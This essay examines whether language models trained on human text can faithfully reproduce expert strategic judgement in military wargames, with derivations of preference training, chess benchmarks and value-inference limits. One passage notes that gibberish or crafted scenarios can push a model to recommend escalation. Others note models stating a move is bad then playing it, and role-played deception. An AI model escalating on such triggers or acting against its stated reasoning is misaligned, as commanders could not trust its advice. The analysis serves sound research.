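# Whether language models that imitate human conversation can be relied on to reproduce human strategic judgement

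## What do language models learn from people?

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on very large collections of human writing and then adjust them using human ratings. The resulting systems converse so much like people that researchers now use them as stand-ins for human subjects, and governments have tested them as aids to military decision-making. Some proposals would go further and have a model replace a human player or adviser in a simulated crisis. A model in that role has to reproduce human judgement about what another party will do. How far it can do so depends on what models learn from people in training, and on what "reproduce" means.

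### Pretraining: predicting the next piece of text

Training starts with pretraining. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the opening of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness what this one process produces.

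The quantity that training lowers is the next-token loss. In the notation of Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})\right]$$

where $x_{1:k}$ is the text so far, $x_{k+1}$ is the token that follows it, and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for that token. The average runs over the training text. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6.

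A language model gets the lowest average loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose an opening occurs 100 times, followed by "waited" 70 times and "attacked" 30 times. A model that gives "waited" a probability of 0.7 and "attacked" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on this opening. If it gives "waited" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.76. If it gives "waited" a probability of 1, the loss is infinite, because it gave zero probability to a word that occurred 30 times.

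This holds in general, and the proof is short. Write $p$ for the frequencies in the text and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The loss on one opening splits in two:

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w) + \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at least $\sum p - \sum q = 0$, because $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$. It equals zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses this decomposition and adds that no real model reaches the optimum, because data, training procedure and model are all limited.

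Izzo measured how closely real models' probabilities match the frequencies in text, using the Pythia family, openly documented research models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The two were almost identical on 20% of a test sample, and agreement generally rose with model size and training. The sample deliberately over-represented short and frequently repeated strings, so the share in ordinary text would be different. The rest of the sample included a long tail of large mismatches. The models also had trouble with common openings that people continue in many different ways, which bears directly on human choices.

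Pythia is small and old by the standards of 2026, and prediction has since improved quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models, each measured after pretraining only. Their loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, so these figures don't show that the models became better at predicting people.

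A low loss does not mean that a model has copied human decision-making, for two reasons. First, most long openings occur only once in the training text. Izzo notes that a string of 20 or more tokens is unlikely to recur there except inside a longer duplicate. In a new situation, the model therefore has no frequencies to match and has to extrapolate from related passages. Second, the loss measures fit to frequencies in writing, and how often authors write about an attack differs from how often governments order one.

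Still, predicting what people write takes more than counting words. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A pretrained model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. They argue that to produce that ending, the model must represent what each character wants and knows. They think pretraining produces something like an author who can write many characters, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, and it leaves open whether the model has aims of its own.

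### Preference training and checkable results

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and other scraps of web text. Tülu 3, which had been trained further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

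Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training". It usually starts with instruction tuning, a short period of training on example answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that this step keeps the next-token loss, so the model is still imitating text, but from a narrower and tidier collection. Increasingly, other models write that text. Lambert reports that they wrote most of the about one million examples Tülu 3 learned from.

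Preference training comes next and has a different objective. In the recipe that OpenAI published for its InstructGPT model in 2022, people compared alternative answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then produced answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage, the language model learns which answers people prefer. A rater who prefers a calm, well-organised paragraph about a naval standoff has shown what they like to read, but perhaps very little about what they would do in command of a ship.

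The third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, uses a program instead of raters. The program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If the task is to add up all the primes below 20, any working that leads to 77 gets the same reward, whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way. The model tries each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems.

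This stage was small at first. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in January 2025, at 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. By 2026 a single experiment on the method could use between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and the method's share of the total was still growing. Many developers also dropped a penalty, standard in preference training, that keeps the model close to its starting point. They wanted the model to explore more freely, but dropping the penalty also lets it move further from what it learned from human text.

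So the models of 2025 and 2026 are only partly imitators, and the difference can be measured. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They then measured how much probability various models gave to what each participant actually did. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. On average the gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, but across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models the gap for instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

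Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were less accurate than their base versions even at predicting the usual human answer. Their poorer match to human behaviour therefore cannot be explained only by their answers varying less than people's do. The study compared three families of openly released models and none of the flagship systems from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect much heavier post-training to make models less similar to their base versions, but they had not found the assistant becoming less like a human character during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

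### Strategic judgement, and the games used to study it

Most human decisions in those transcripts are simple, such as whether a string of letters is an English word. Strategic judgement, by contrast, means choosing under uncertainty when the outcome also depends on what others decide. The exercise in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is a good example. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait, with many small Chinese militia vessels close by. Advisers must tell the president when the American ships may fire.

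The president tells the advisers to protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid an escalating crisis with China, in that order of priority. These aims can conflict, since shooting early may save sailors but start the crisis. The advice also depends heavily on what the advisers believe about the other side, because vessels sent to provoke a fight call for a different response from vessels sent to make a show and go home. Attitude to risk matters too, since two advisers who both put the chance of an attack at one in five may still disagree about whether to wait. And because the advice comes from a group, it depends on whether someone who thinks the others are wrong will say so.

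The exercise is a wargame, in which players read a scenario and make decisions for the parties to a conflict. In many games a control team works out the consequences and writes the next round, and afterwards everyone discusses what they did and why. In the carrier game, 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and academic research played in 48 teams. The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions, and the researchers randomly varied parts of the scenario.

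Some wargames train people, and others are used to answer a question. The second kind is valuable because the events of most interest are rare or have never happened. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that no one has observed a nuclear war between states, so analysts put experienced people into an invented one and watch. Players bring professional habits and tolerances for risk that an interview might never reveal, and a team can calm its members or make them more aggressive. Panda and Reddie therefore value a game for showing how and why players decide, as well as what they decide. They conclude that games played entirely by language models produce data about language models.

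That conclusion is hard to dispute for anyone studying the reasoning itself, but it is less secure for an analyst who only needs to know how often experts would open fire. Such an analyst might be able to use a model if somebody had first compared its choices with those of experts in similar games.

### Four ways to match, and a separate test of quality

The disagreement is partly about what a model has to reproduce. Suppose 100 expert teams play the carrier game, and 60 hold fire, 30 fire warning shots and 10 shoot to disable a vessel.

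A model meets the least demanding standard if its recommendations are worded like an expert's. Pretraining optimizes for this almost directly, so success is unsurprising and is weak evidence of which recommendation the model will make.

The next standard is that the model's most common choice matches that of the human teams. A model that holds fire in all 100 runs meets this standard. That may be enough for guessing what a typical team would do, but it doesn't help a planner worried about the ten teams that shoot.

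Under a stricter standard, a model must reproduce the spread of human choices and change its choices as people do when the situation changes. Its choices must split close to 60, 30 and 10, and if a briefing that China wants to escalate moves the experts to 35, 40 and 25, the model must move with them. The second requirement rules out a model that matches the human frequencies in one scenario but doesn't adjust its choices in others. Lamparth and colleagues could test the second requirement because they varied the accuracy of a new weapon, the training of its crew and China's posture, then compared which changes affected the humans and which affected the models. Binz and colleagues used a measure that also tests for the spread. It is the next-token loss applied only to the participants' responses, and it is higher when a model rules out an answer that some people gave.

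The most demanding standard requires the model to reach its choices by the same process as the experts, weighing what they weighed, including dissent. Making each choice as often as the experts do does not show this, since one team may hold fire because it is confident the boats will leave and another because it fears the president. Evidence about process is also harder to get, for both people and models, because an explanation given afterwards may differ from what produced the decision.

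All four concern fidelity, meaning how closely a model's choices match those of the people it stands in for. Decision quality is how good a choice is by some stated standard. A model can have either without the other. Marks and colleagues recall that neural networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game, but those programs are poor guides to what a human opponent will do next. Conversely, a perfect copy of a hurried and overconfident staff would repeat its mistakes. A model that stops making a common human error becomes a better adviser but a less accurate stand-in for people in research. Binz and colleagues suspect that this trade-off explains part of their result, since the gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks, where people rely on rules of thumb and post-training rewards the correct answer.

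The distinction is hard to apply to wargames. Lamparth and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by the US military to replace human players with computer models, which led to play that looked more "rational" but also to more use of nuclear weapons. Judging whether that play was better or worse requires a standard. Their own game is designed so that no action is best, including doing nothing. Researchers can use it to measure how far a model's choices differ from those of 48 expert teams, but not to rank the model against the teams.

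## How does imitating a judgement differ from sharing the values behind it?

A model that matches expert teams in one wargame may choose differently from them in the next. It should also match them in scenarios nobody has tried if it weighs lives, ships and the risk of war roughly as they do. But if it has only learned what people tend to write after such a scenario, the match may end where scenarios stop resembling its training text. The first case would require internalisation, which means having values or decision rules that govern choices in new situations as well as in those seen in training.

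In *Why the Military Can't Trust AI* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Max Lamparth, first author of the carrier-game study, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, doubt that training gives a model the values behind human judgements. They argue that developers show a model examples of the behaviour they want and hope it learns the rule behind them, but have little control over whether it learns the intended one. Some developers now write a "constitution" of principles for the model's behaviour, which Lamparth and Schneider think may give developers some control.

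Lamparth and Schneider's argument seems right to me only in its modest form, because they also make a stronger claim.

A language model that imitates human judgement may also have learned the intended rule behind it, though nobody can guarantee that it has. Some argue that models cannot internalise values at all, so nobody can reliably predict what one will do when the stakes are high. The lack of a guarantee does not prove that models are incapable of this. Military academies also teach by example and cannot inspect what a cadet has absorbed, but their instructors rely on long experience of how people carry lessons from exercises into real operations. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, which is a good reason for caution.

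### Illegal moves in chess

In *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (Carnegie Council, 2024), Lamparth points out that a model may be able to name the standard chess openings and strategies and still confidently propose illegal moves. Lamparth attributes this to a "lack of internalization of concepts" and predicts that such errors will shrink as models improve but never fully disappear, whatever the training data.

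Newer models can be checked using ChessBenchLLM, a public leaderboard where language models play full games against chess programs and each other. Each model receives the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. *ChessArena* (2025) found that illegal moves rose significantly without such a list. The last column below gives the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves, calculated from the leaderboard's figures as $1-r^{40}$, where $r$ is the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt. The formula assumes that errors are independent.

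| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Games | Legal at first attempt | Chance of an illegal attempt in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | 299 | 47.8% | over 99% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9% | over 99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 99.6% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 195 | 87.1% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | April 2026 | 20 | 93.1% | 94% |
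| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 8% |

Language models used to make illegal chess moves routinely but now rarely do, at least when they reason before answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was an early exception. It almost always moved legally in 2023, while the chat model of the same generation failed about half the time. The two models differ in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it does show that the essay's example described particular models rather than a limit on what a language model could do. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found that performance varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation.

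It is harder to tell whether the errors will ever vanish, because ChessBenchLLM has few games for most new models. Gemini 4 Argon attempted no illegal moves in six games at its high setting. If each game lasted 40 moves, a model with a true error rate of 1.2% would still play six games without an illegal attempt about one time in twenty.

The timing of the errors fits Lamparth's worry better than their number does. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran chess matches between leading models of February 2026, again without a list of legal moves. Errors clustered late in the game, and the weaker models made many more illegal moves as play went on. Openings recur across thousands of published games, whereas a late position has usually never occurred before. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Late positions may also be harder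 for other reasons, such as the longer record of moves.

A model can also be skilled at a task without a firm grasp of the rules that define it. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study from December 2025, presented models with 500 impossible chess positions, some with two white kings. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96% of them and GPT-5.1 rejected 90%. DeepSeek Chat rejected only 44% and gave most of the others a numerical evaluation, as if they were ordinary positions. The models that evaluated normal positions most accurately were not consistently the ones that noticed impossible positions.

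An illegal move is still only weak evidence that a player hasn't learned the rule. People make illegal moves too, and competitive chess has a penalty for them. Chess also doesn't involve values in the sense that matters for an adviser, since a program can check whether a move is legal but not whether someone cares enough about a crew.

### Why choices alone do not reveal values

The natural way to find out what someone values is to watch what they choose. In AI research, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function gives each action in each situation a numerical score. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified a basic obstacle to this inference. Even if the observed person always acts optimally, a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. One of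 them gives every action a score of zero, which makes every choice equally good.

Real people don't act optimally, which makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person's reward function $R$ from a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, haste and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi$, meaning what the person does in each situation, and has to find a pair for which

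$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Take an officer who holds fire in every exercise. At least four accounts fit:

- The officer wants to avoid war and chooses sensibly, $(p, R)$.
- The officer wants war and is perfectly inept at starting one, $(-p, -R)$.
- The officer wants nothing and holds fire from fixed habit, $(p_\pi, 0)$.
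- The officer wants only to perform these exact actions, and performs them, $(p_g, R_\pi)$.

The inept warmonger fits because Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Reversing both parts therefore gives $-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, the original behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't rule out the last three, which most people would dismiss as contrived. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the account based on habit contains hardly anything else, so it is among the shortest. The inept warmonger account is only two minus signs longer than the sensible officer account. They also argue, but do not prove, that the account people would accept is longer than the contrived ones, since it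 must specify every human bias and its strength.

More observation doesn't help either, because the result already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly and can predict every action. Even a flawless imitator would not have learned from behaviour alone what the people it imitates want. Since people do manage to read each other's aims, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Those assumptions are why it seems absurd to interpret a human officer as an inept warmonger. There is less support for applying them to a program, though the program did learn from human writing.

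### Two cautious advisers

Suppose two advisers, Ines and Paul, serve the same naval commander. Ines estimates how many people each option would kill and recommends the one with the lower estimate. Paul has read a lot of cautious advice and recommends whichever option sounds most like it, so he prefers options that say "hold", "monitor" or "wait" to those that say "enter" or "intercept".

In 200 ordinary incidents the option that sounded cautious was also the safer one, and the advisers agreed every time. Their record gives the commander no help in telling them apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an adviser weighs harm rather than copies wording change only by the factor

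$$\prod_{i=1}^{200}\frac{P(\text{advice}_i\mid \text{weighs harm})}{P(\text{advice}_i\mid \text{copies wording})}$$

Both rules predicted the same advice in each incident, so every term is 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how many more incidents of this kind we add.

Then a patrol boat with 20 people aboard loses its engine and drifts towards a minefield in disputed waters. If the commander waits, there is a 30% chance that the boat hits a mine and everyone aboard dies. Sending a tug carries a 5% chance of a clash that would kill 40 people. On average, waiting would kill 6 people and sending the tug would kill 2. Ines recommends sending the tug, while Paul recommends monitoring the situation and probably argues well for restraint.

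One disagreement doesn't prove that their values differ. If Ines had put the chance of hitting a mine at 5%, she would have expected waiting to lead to one death and would have agreed with Paul. The commander therefore needs to ask for the estimates as well as the recommendation. This is a small example of the planner problem, since a choice reflects beliefs and skill as well as aims.

### What good prediction may require

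Paul is a crude imitator, but a model may have to be much less crude to predict people well. Marks and colleagues' example of the lukewarm job reference suggests this, because one character's secret wish explains the ending. Someone who predicted Ines's advice from its wording would do well for 200 incidents and then fail, while a predictor that estimated deaths as she does would keep succeeding. Training on varied enough examples should therefore favour the second method.

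Chess allows a clean experiment because researchers can control exactly what a model has seen. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes small models trained only on games in which no king was ever in check. The researchers tested them on pairs of positions with a king in check. Both positions in a pair offered the same two moves by the same piece, but a different one was legal in each. A model that always favoured the same move would get no pair right, and random guessing would get 25% right. The four models preferred the legal move in both positions in 57% to 72% of pairs. They had probably picked up from ordinary play that players never leave a king open to capture, and they extended this, though not reliably, to a situation absent from their training.

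If a model estimated what a commander wants and always acted on that estimate, in familiar and unfamiliar cases alike, the commander's aims would govern its choices, which is all that internalisation requires as defined here. A sceptic can object that representing a motive is different from having it, since a poker player may understand an opponent's greed without sharing it. But if the model matched people under every change of circumstance, "mere imitation" would describe only how it acquired its judgement, not how it behaves. Whether the model cares about the crew could still matter for deciding who is responsible for a death, but not for an analyst who wants to know what the commander would do.

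A model that matched human judgements completely would therefore reproduce them faithfully, even if the values behind them stayed unknown. But an adviser expected to do better than the people it learned from must know what they were trying to achieve, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that it cannot learn this by copying people's choices.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a third account, in which the model plays a character rather than holding values or merely repeating phrases. The opening instructions describe the character, and the model continues as someone fitting that description would. The rest of the conversation can add to the character or replace it. In this account, the character may have beliefs and aims but the underlying model has none, which the paper calls role-play "all the way down".

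The game of twenty questions illustrates the difference. A person who agrees to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot need not choose one, and can simply give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the chatbot regenerate its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A model advising a commander may be similar. Its early replies may be consistent with both a character who would fire and one who would wait, without committing the model to either.

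Two parts of the account are now dated. Shanahan and colleagues limited it to base models and said the effect of later training was unclear. Marks and colleagues' more recent view is that this training selects a particular character, which would make the adviser steadier. Shanahan and colleagues also noted that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, and current reasoning models do write out reasoning before they answer. Neither development weakens Shanahan and colleagues' warning that once a model can send email or spend money, the difference between playing an agent and being one looks "a little moot".

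### Four ways to tell them apart

One approach is to change the commander's aims. If the orders now put avoiding a clash above saving the crew, Ines switches from sending the tug to waiting, while Paul recommends waiting under either set of orders. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give mathematical support for varying the circumstances. They show that if an agent's choices contain a known kind of randomness, an observer can identify its reward function by watching it pursue that same function in sufficiently different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies if nobody knows how the agent turns aims into choices.

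A model given new aims should also change its advice in a way that makes sense. Lamparth's essay mentions a model that became more likely to open fire when told to avoid friendly casualties. An adviser with values of its own should also resist some instructions. Lamparth expects that developers could train a model to favour peace, but that a few words of gibberish or a carefully built scenario could still make it escalate. A cautious human adviser might be wrong about the mines, but would not start recommending war because of gibberish.

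The reverse test changes only irrelevant wording, so the advice should stay the same. If the options become "leave the crew adrift" and "begin a rescue", Ines still sends the tug, but Paul now agrees with her. Chess has an exact version of this test. Rotating a board without pawns preserves every relation between the pieces, so the evaluation should not change. People also fail such tests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. An accurate imitation of people would be affected by the same irrelevant details.

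The most direct way to tell the two advisers apart is to give them an unfamiliar case, but outsiders rarely know what a commercial model has already seen. One way round this is to change the rules of a familiar game. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released in early 2026, on a chess variant in which a capture also destroys the pieces around it. The positions were chosen to trap a player who relies on ordinary patterns. The models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much as their moves on the same positions under standard rules. More reasoning reduced these losses but did not eliminate the gap. Human chess players would probably make more mistakes in atomic chess too, so a fair test of how well the models reproduce human judgement would need human results on the same positions.

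The atomic games also show why it helps to compare what a model says with what it does. In some of them, the model wrote that a move was bad under the new rules and then played it anyway. Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating an answer many times to see whether the model is inventing it, because invented answers vary widely. They also suggest asking in different contexts, which can expose a role-played deceiver, such as a car dealer who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage. People break their own stated rules too, so this inconsistency doesn't make a model unlike them. But because of it, an officer who approves a model's reasoning has not yet checked its recommendation.

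## What is lost when a model learns the answer most people prefer?

Suppose again that expert teams in the carrier game split 60/30/10 between holding fire, firing warning shots and shooting to disable a vessel. If a developer trained a model on the same experts' ratings of its advice, the model might recommend holding fire almost every time. This could happen even with honest raters and plenty of data, because preference training isn't designed to reproduce the split in opinion.

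### From ratings to answers

To turn raters' choices between two answers into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, then $e^{r(A)-r(B)}=60/40=1.5$, and A's reward is higher by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41.

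If the reward were all that counted in training, the best policy would be to give A every time, because A always earns more. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a majority of 51% would be enough for this. Standard preference training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

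Here $\pi$ stands for the trained model's probabilities, $\pi_0$ for the starting model's, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so with a small $\beta$ the trained model can differ greatly from the starting one.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Define

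$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the quantity to maximise into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

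With two answers, and a share $p$ of raters preferring A, the result is

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives both answers equally often and raters prefer A by 60 to 40, a model trained with a $\beta$ of 1 gives A 60% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ratio becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives A for other splits.

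| Raters who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |

A $\beta$ of 0.1 is not extreme, since Rafailov and colleagues used it as their default, with 0.5 for summarising text. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, so these figures show which way training pushes a model but not necessarily where it ends up.

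The same formula works for more than two answers. If the raters' preferences split 60/30/10, as the carrier teams' choices did, and the model starts with the three options equally likely, then with a $\beta$ of 0.1, warning shots appear in about one answer in 1,000 and disabling fire in about one in 60 million.

A $\beta$ of 1 doesn't guarantee fidelity either, because it preserves the raters' split only if the starting model had no preference of its own. Suppose pretraining had already taught the model to answer 60/30/10. Training on ratings with the same split would multiply each share by itself and, after rescaling, produce about 78/20/2. The better the model imitated people before preference training, the more that training would distort its answers. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however much raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call the loss of minority answers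 "preference collapse". In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, the starting model's preference between two answers was often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's was more even.

One proposed fix replaces the penalty for drifting from the starting model with a bonus for variety. A fully optimised model would then match the reward model's split between answers, whatever the starting model preferred. The basic version made one small model produce nearly meaningless text, because most possible strings of words are nonsense and the bonus applied to those too. A version restricted to plausible text reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on one model and 41% on another. The loss of minority answers therefore depends partly on a technical choice that developers could change.

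### When a compromise beats the majority's first choice

Preference training may not follow the majority when there are three or more possible answers, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. When people with different preferences supply the comparisons, the learned rewards rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

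Imagine 100 advisers with three options: (A) withdraw the carrier, (B) hold position and (C) fire warning shots. Fifty-one rank the options A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. Under a Borda count, an option earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. Withdrawing gets 102 points, holding position 149 and warning shots 49. Holding position wins, although most advisers put withdrawal first.

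Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these advisers' comparisons gives holding position a reward about 0.71 higher than withdrawal's, and warning shots one about 0.80 lower than withdrawal's. If the model is equally likely to recommend each option before training and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model recommends holding position 58% of the time, withdrawal 29% and warning shots 13%, even though no adviser ranked warning shots first. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it recommends withdrawal, the first choice of 51 advisers, less than once in 1,000 answers.

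The theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. If the advisers had compared only withdrawing with holding position, withdrawal would have won by 51 to 49. The result therefore depends on which answers raters see, including unpopular ones. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51 advisers who favoured withdrawal falsely ranked warning shots above holding position, withdrawal would win with 102 points, against 100 for warning shots and 98 for holding position.

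Holding position may well be the better recommendation here, since nobody ranks it last. But comparisons record only which answer a person prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose raters mostly come from high-income families. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but may leave some of the others unable to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone when context such as a rater's family income is hidden.

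Pooling ratings can also erase differences between groups. Suppose equal numbers of naval officers and diplomats compare two answers, and 90% of the officers but only 30% of the diplomats prefer the first. Together they prefer it by 60 to 40, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a model that started with no preference gives it 98% of the time. That is close to the officers' 90% but far from the diplomats' 30%. A persona prompt asking for a diplomat's opinion could help only if the model had learned, from pretraining or from ratings of similar prompts, that diplomats answer differently.

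One remedy is to have the reward model learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a mix of ratings, some for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. A model that learned ranges and used the low end of each range as the answer's score did so in 13%, but was slightly less accurate on ordinary requests.

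### The variety that real models lose

Post-trained models lose variety in practice, and recent work suggests that several stages of training contribute. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from every stage of training, and compared 13 models on 15 tasks. The same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data used in earlier training, so the penalty formula cannot be the whole explanation. The loss was in the model itself and did not come from writing out reasoning before an answer.

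Researchers disagree about which stage of training most reduces the variety of models' answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which measured how far 105 language models choose the same answers, describes the dispute. One study it discusses traces the loss of variety within a single model to preference training. Another found that models from different families were already converging after instruction tuning, and argued that this stage amplifies an existing tendency. The census also describes research on 26,000 open-ended requests, in which individual models repeated themselves and different models resembled each other even more strongly. Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

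Training on checkable results can instead give every correct answer a reward of 1. The formula then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so their relative frequencies should not change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why they may change in practice. A real model often cannot reach the ideal distribution, and a small $\beta$ then favours whatever version of the model is correct most often, even if that version produces only a few of the possible correct answers.

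Developers who drop the penalty, as many now do, can expect a greater loss of variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling throughout training without the penalty. With it, models kept some variety but were less accurate on the training tasks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes models towards less variety, and that the penalty only resists this push. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that a rare good answer gets a larger reward than a common one.

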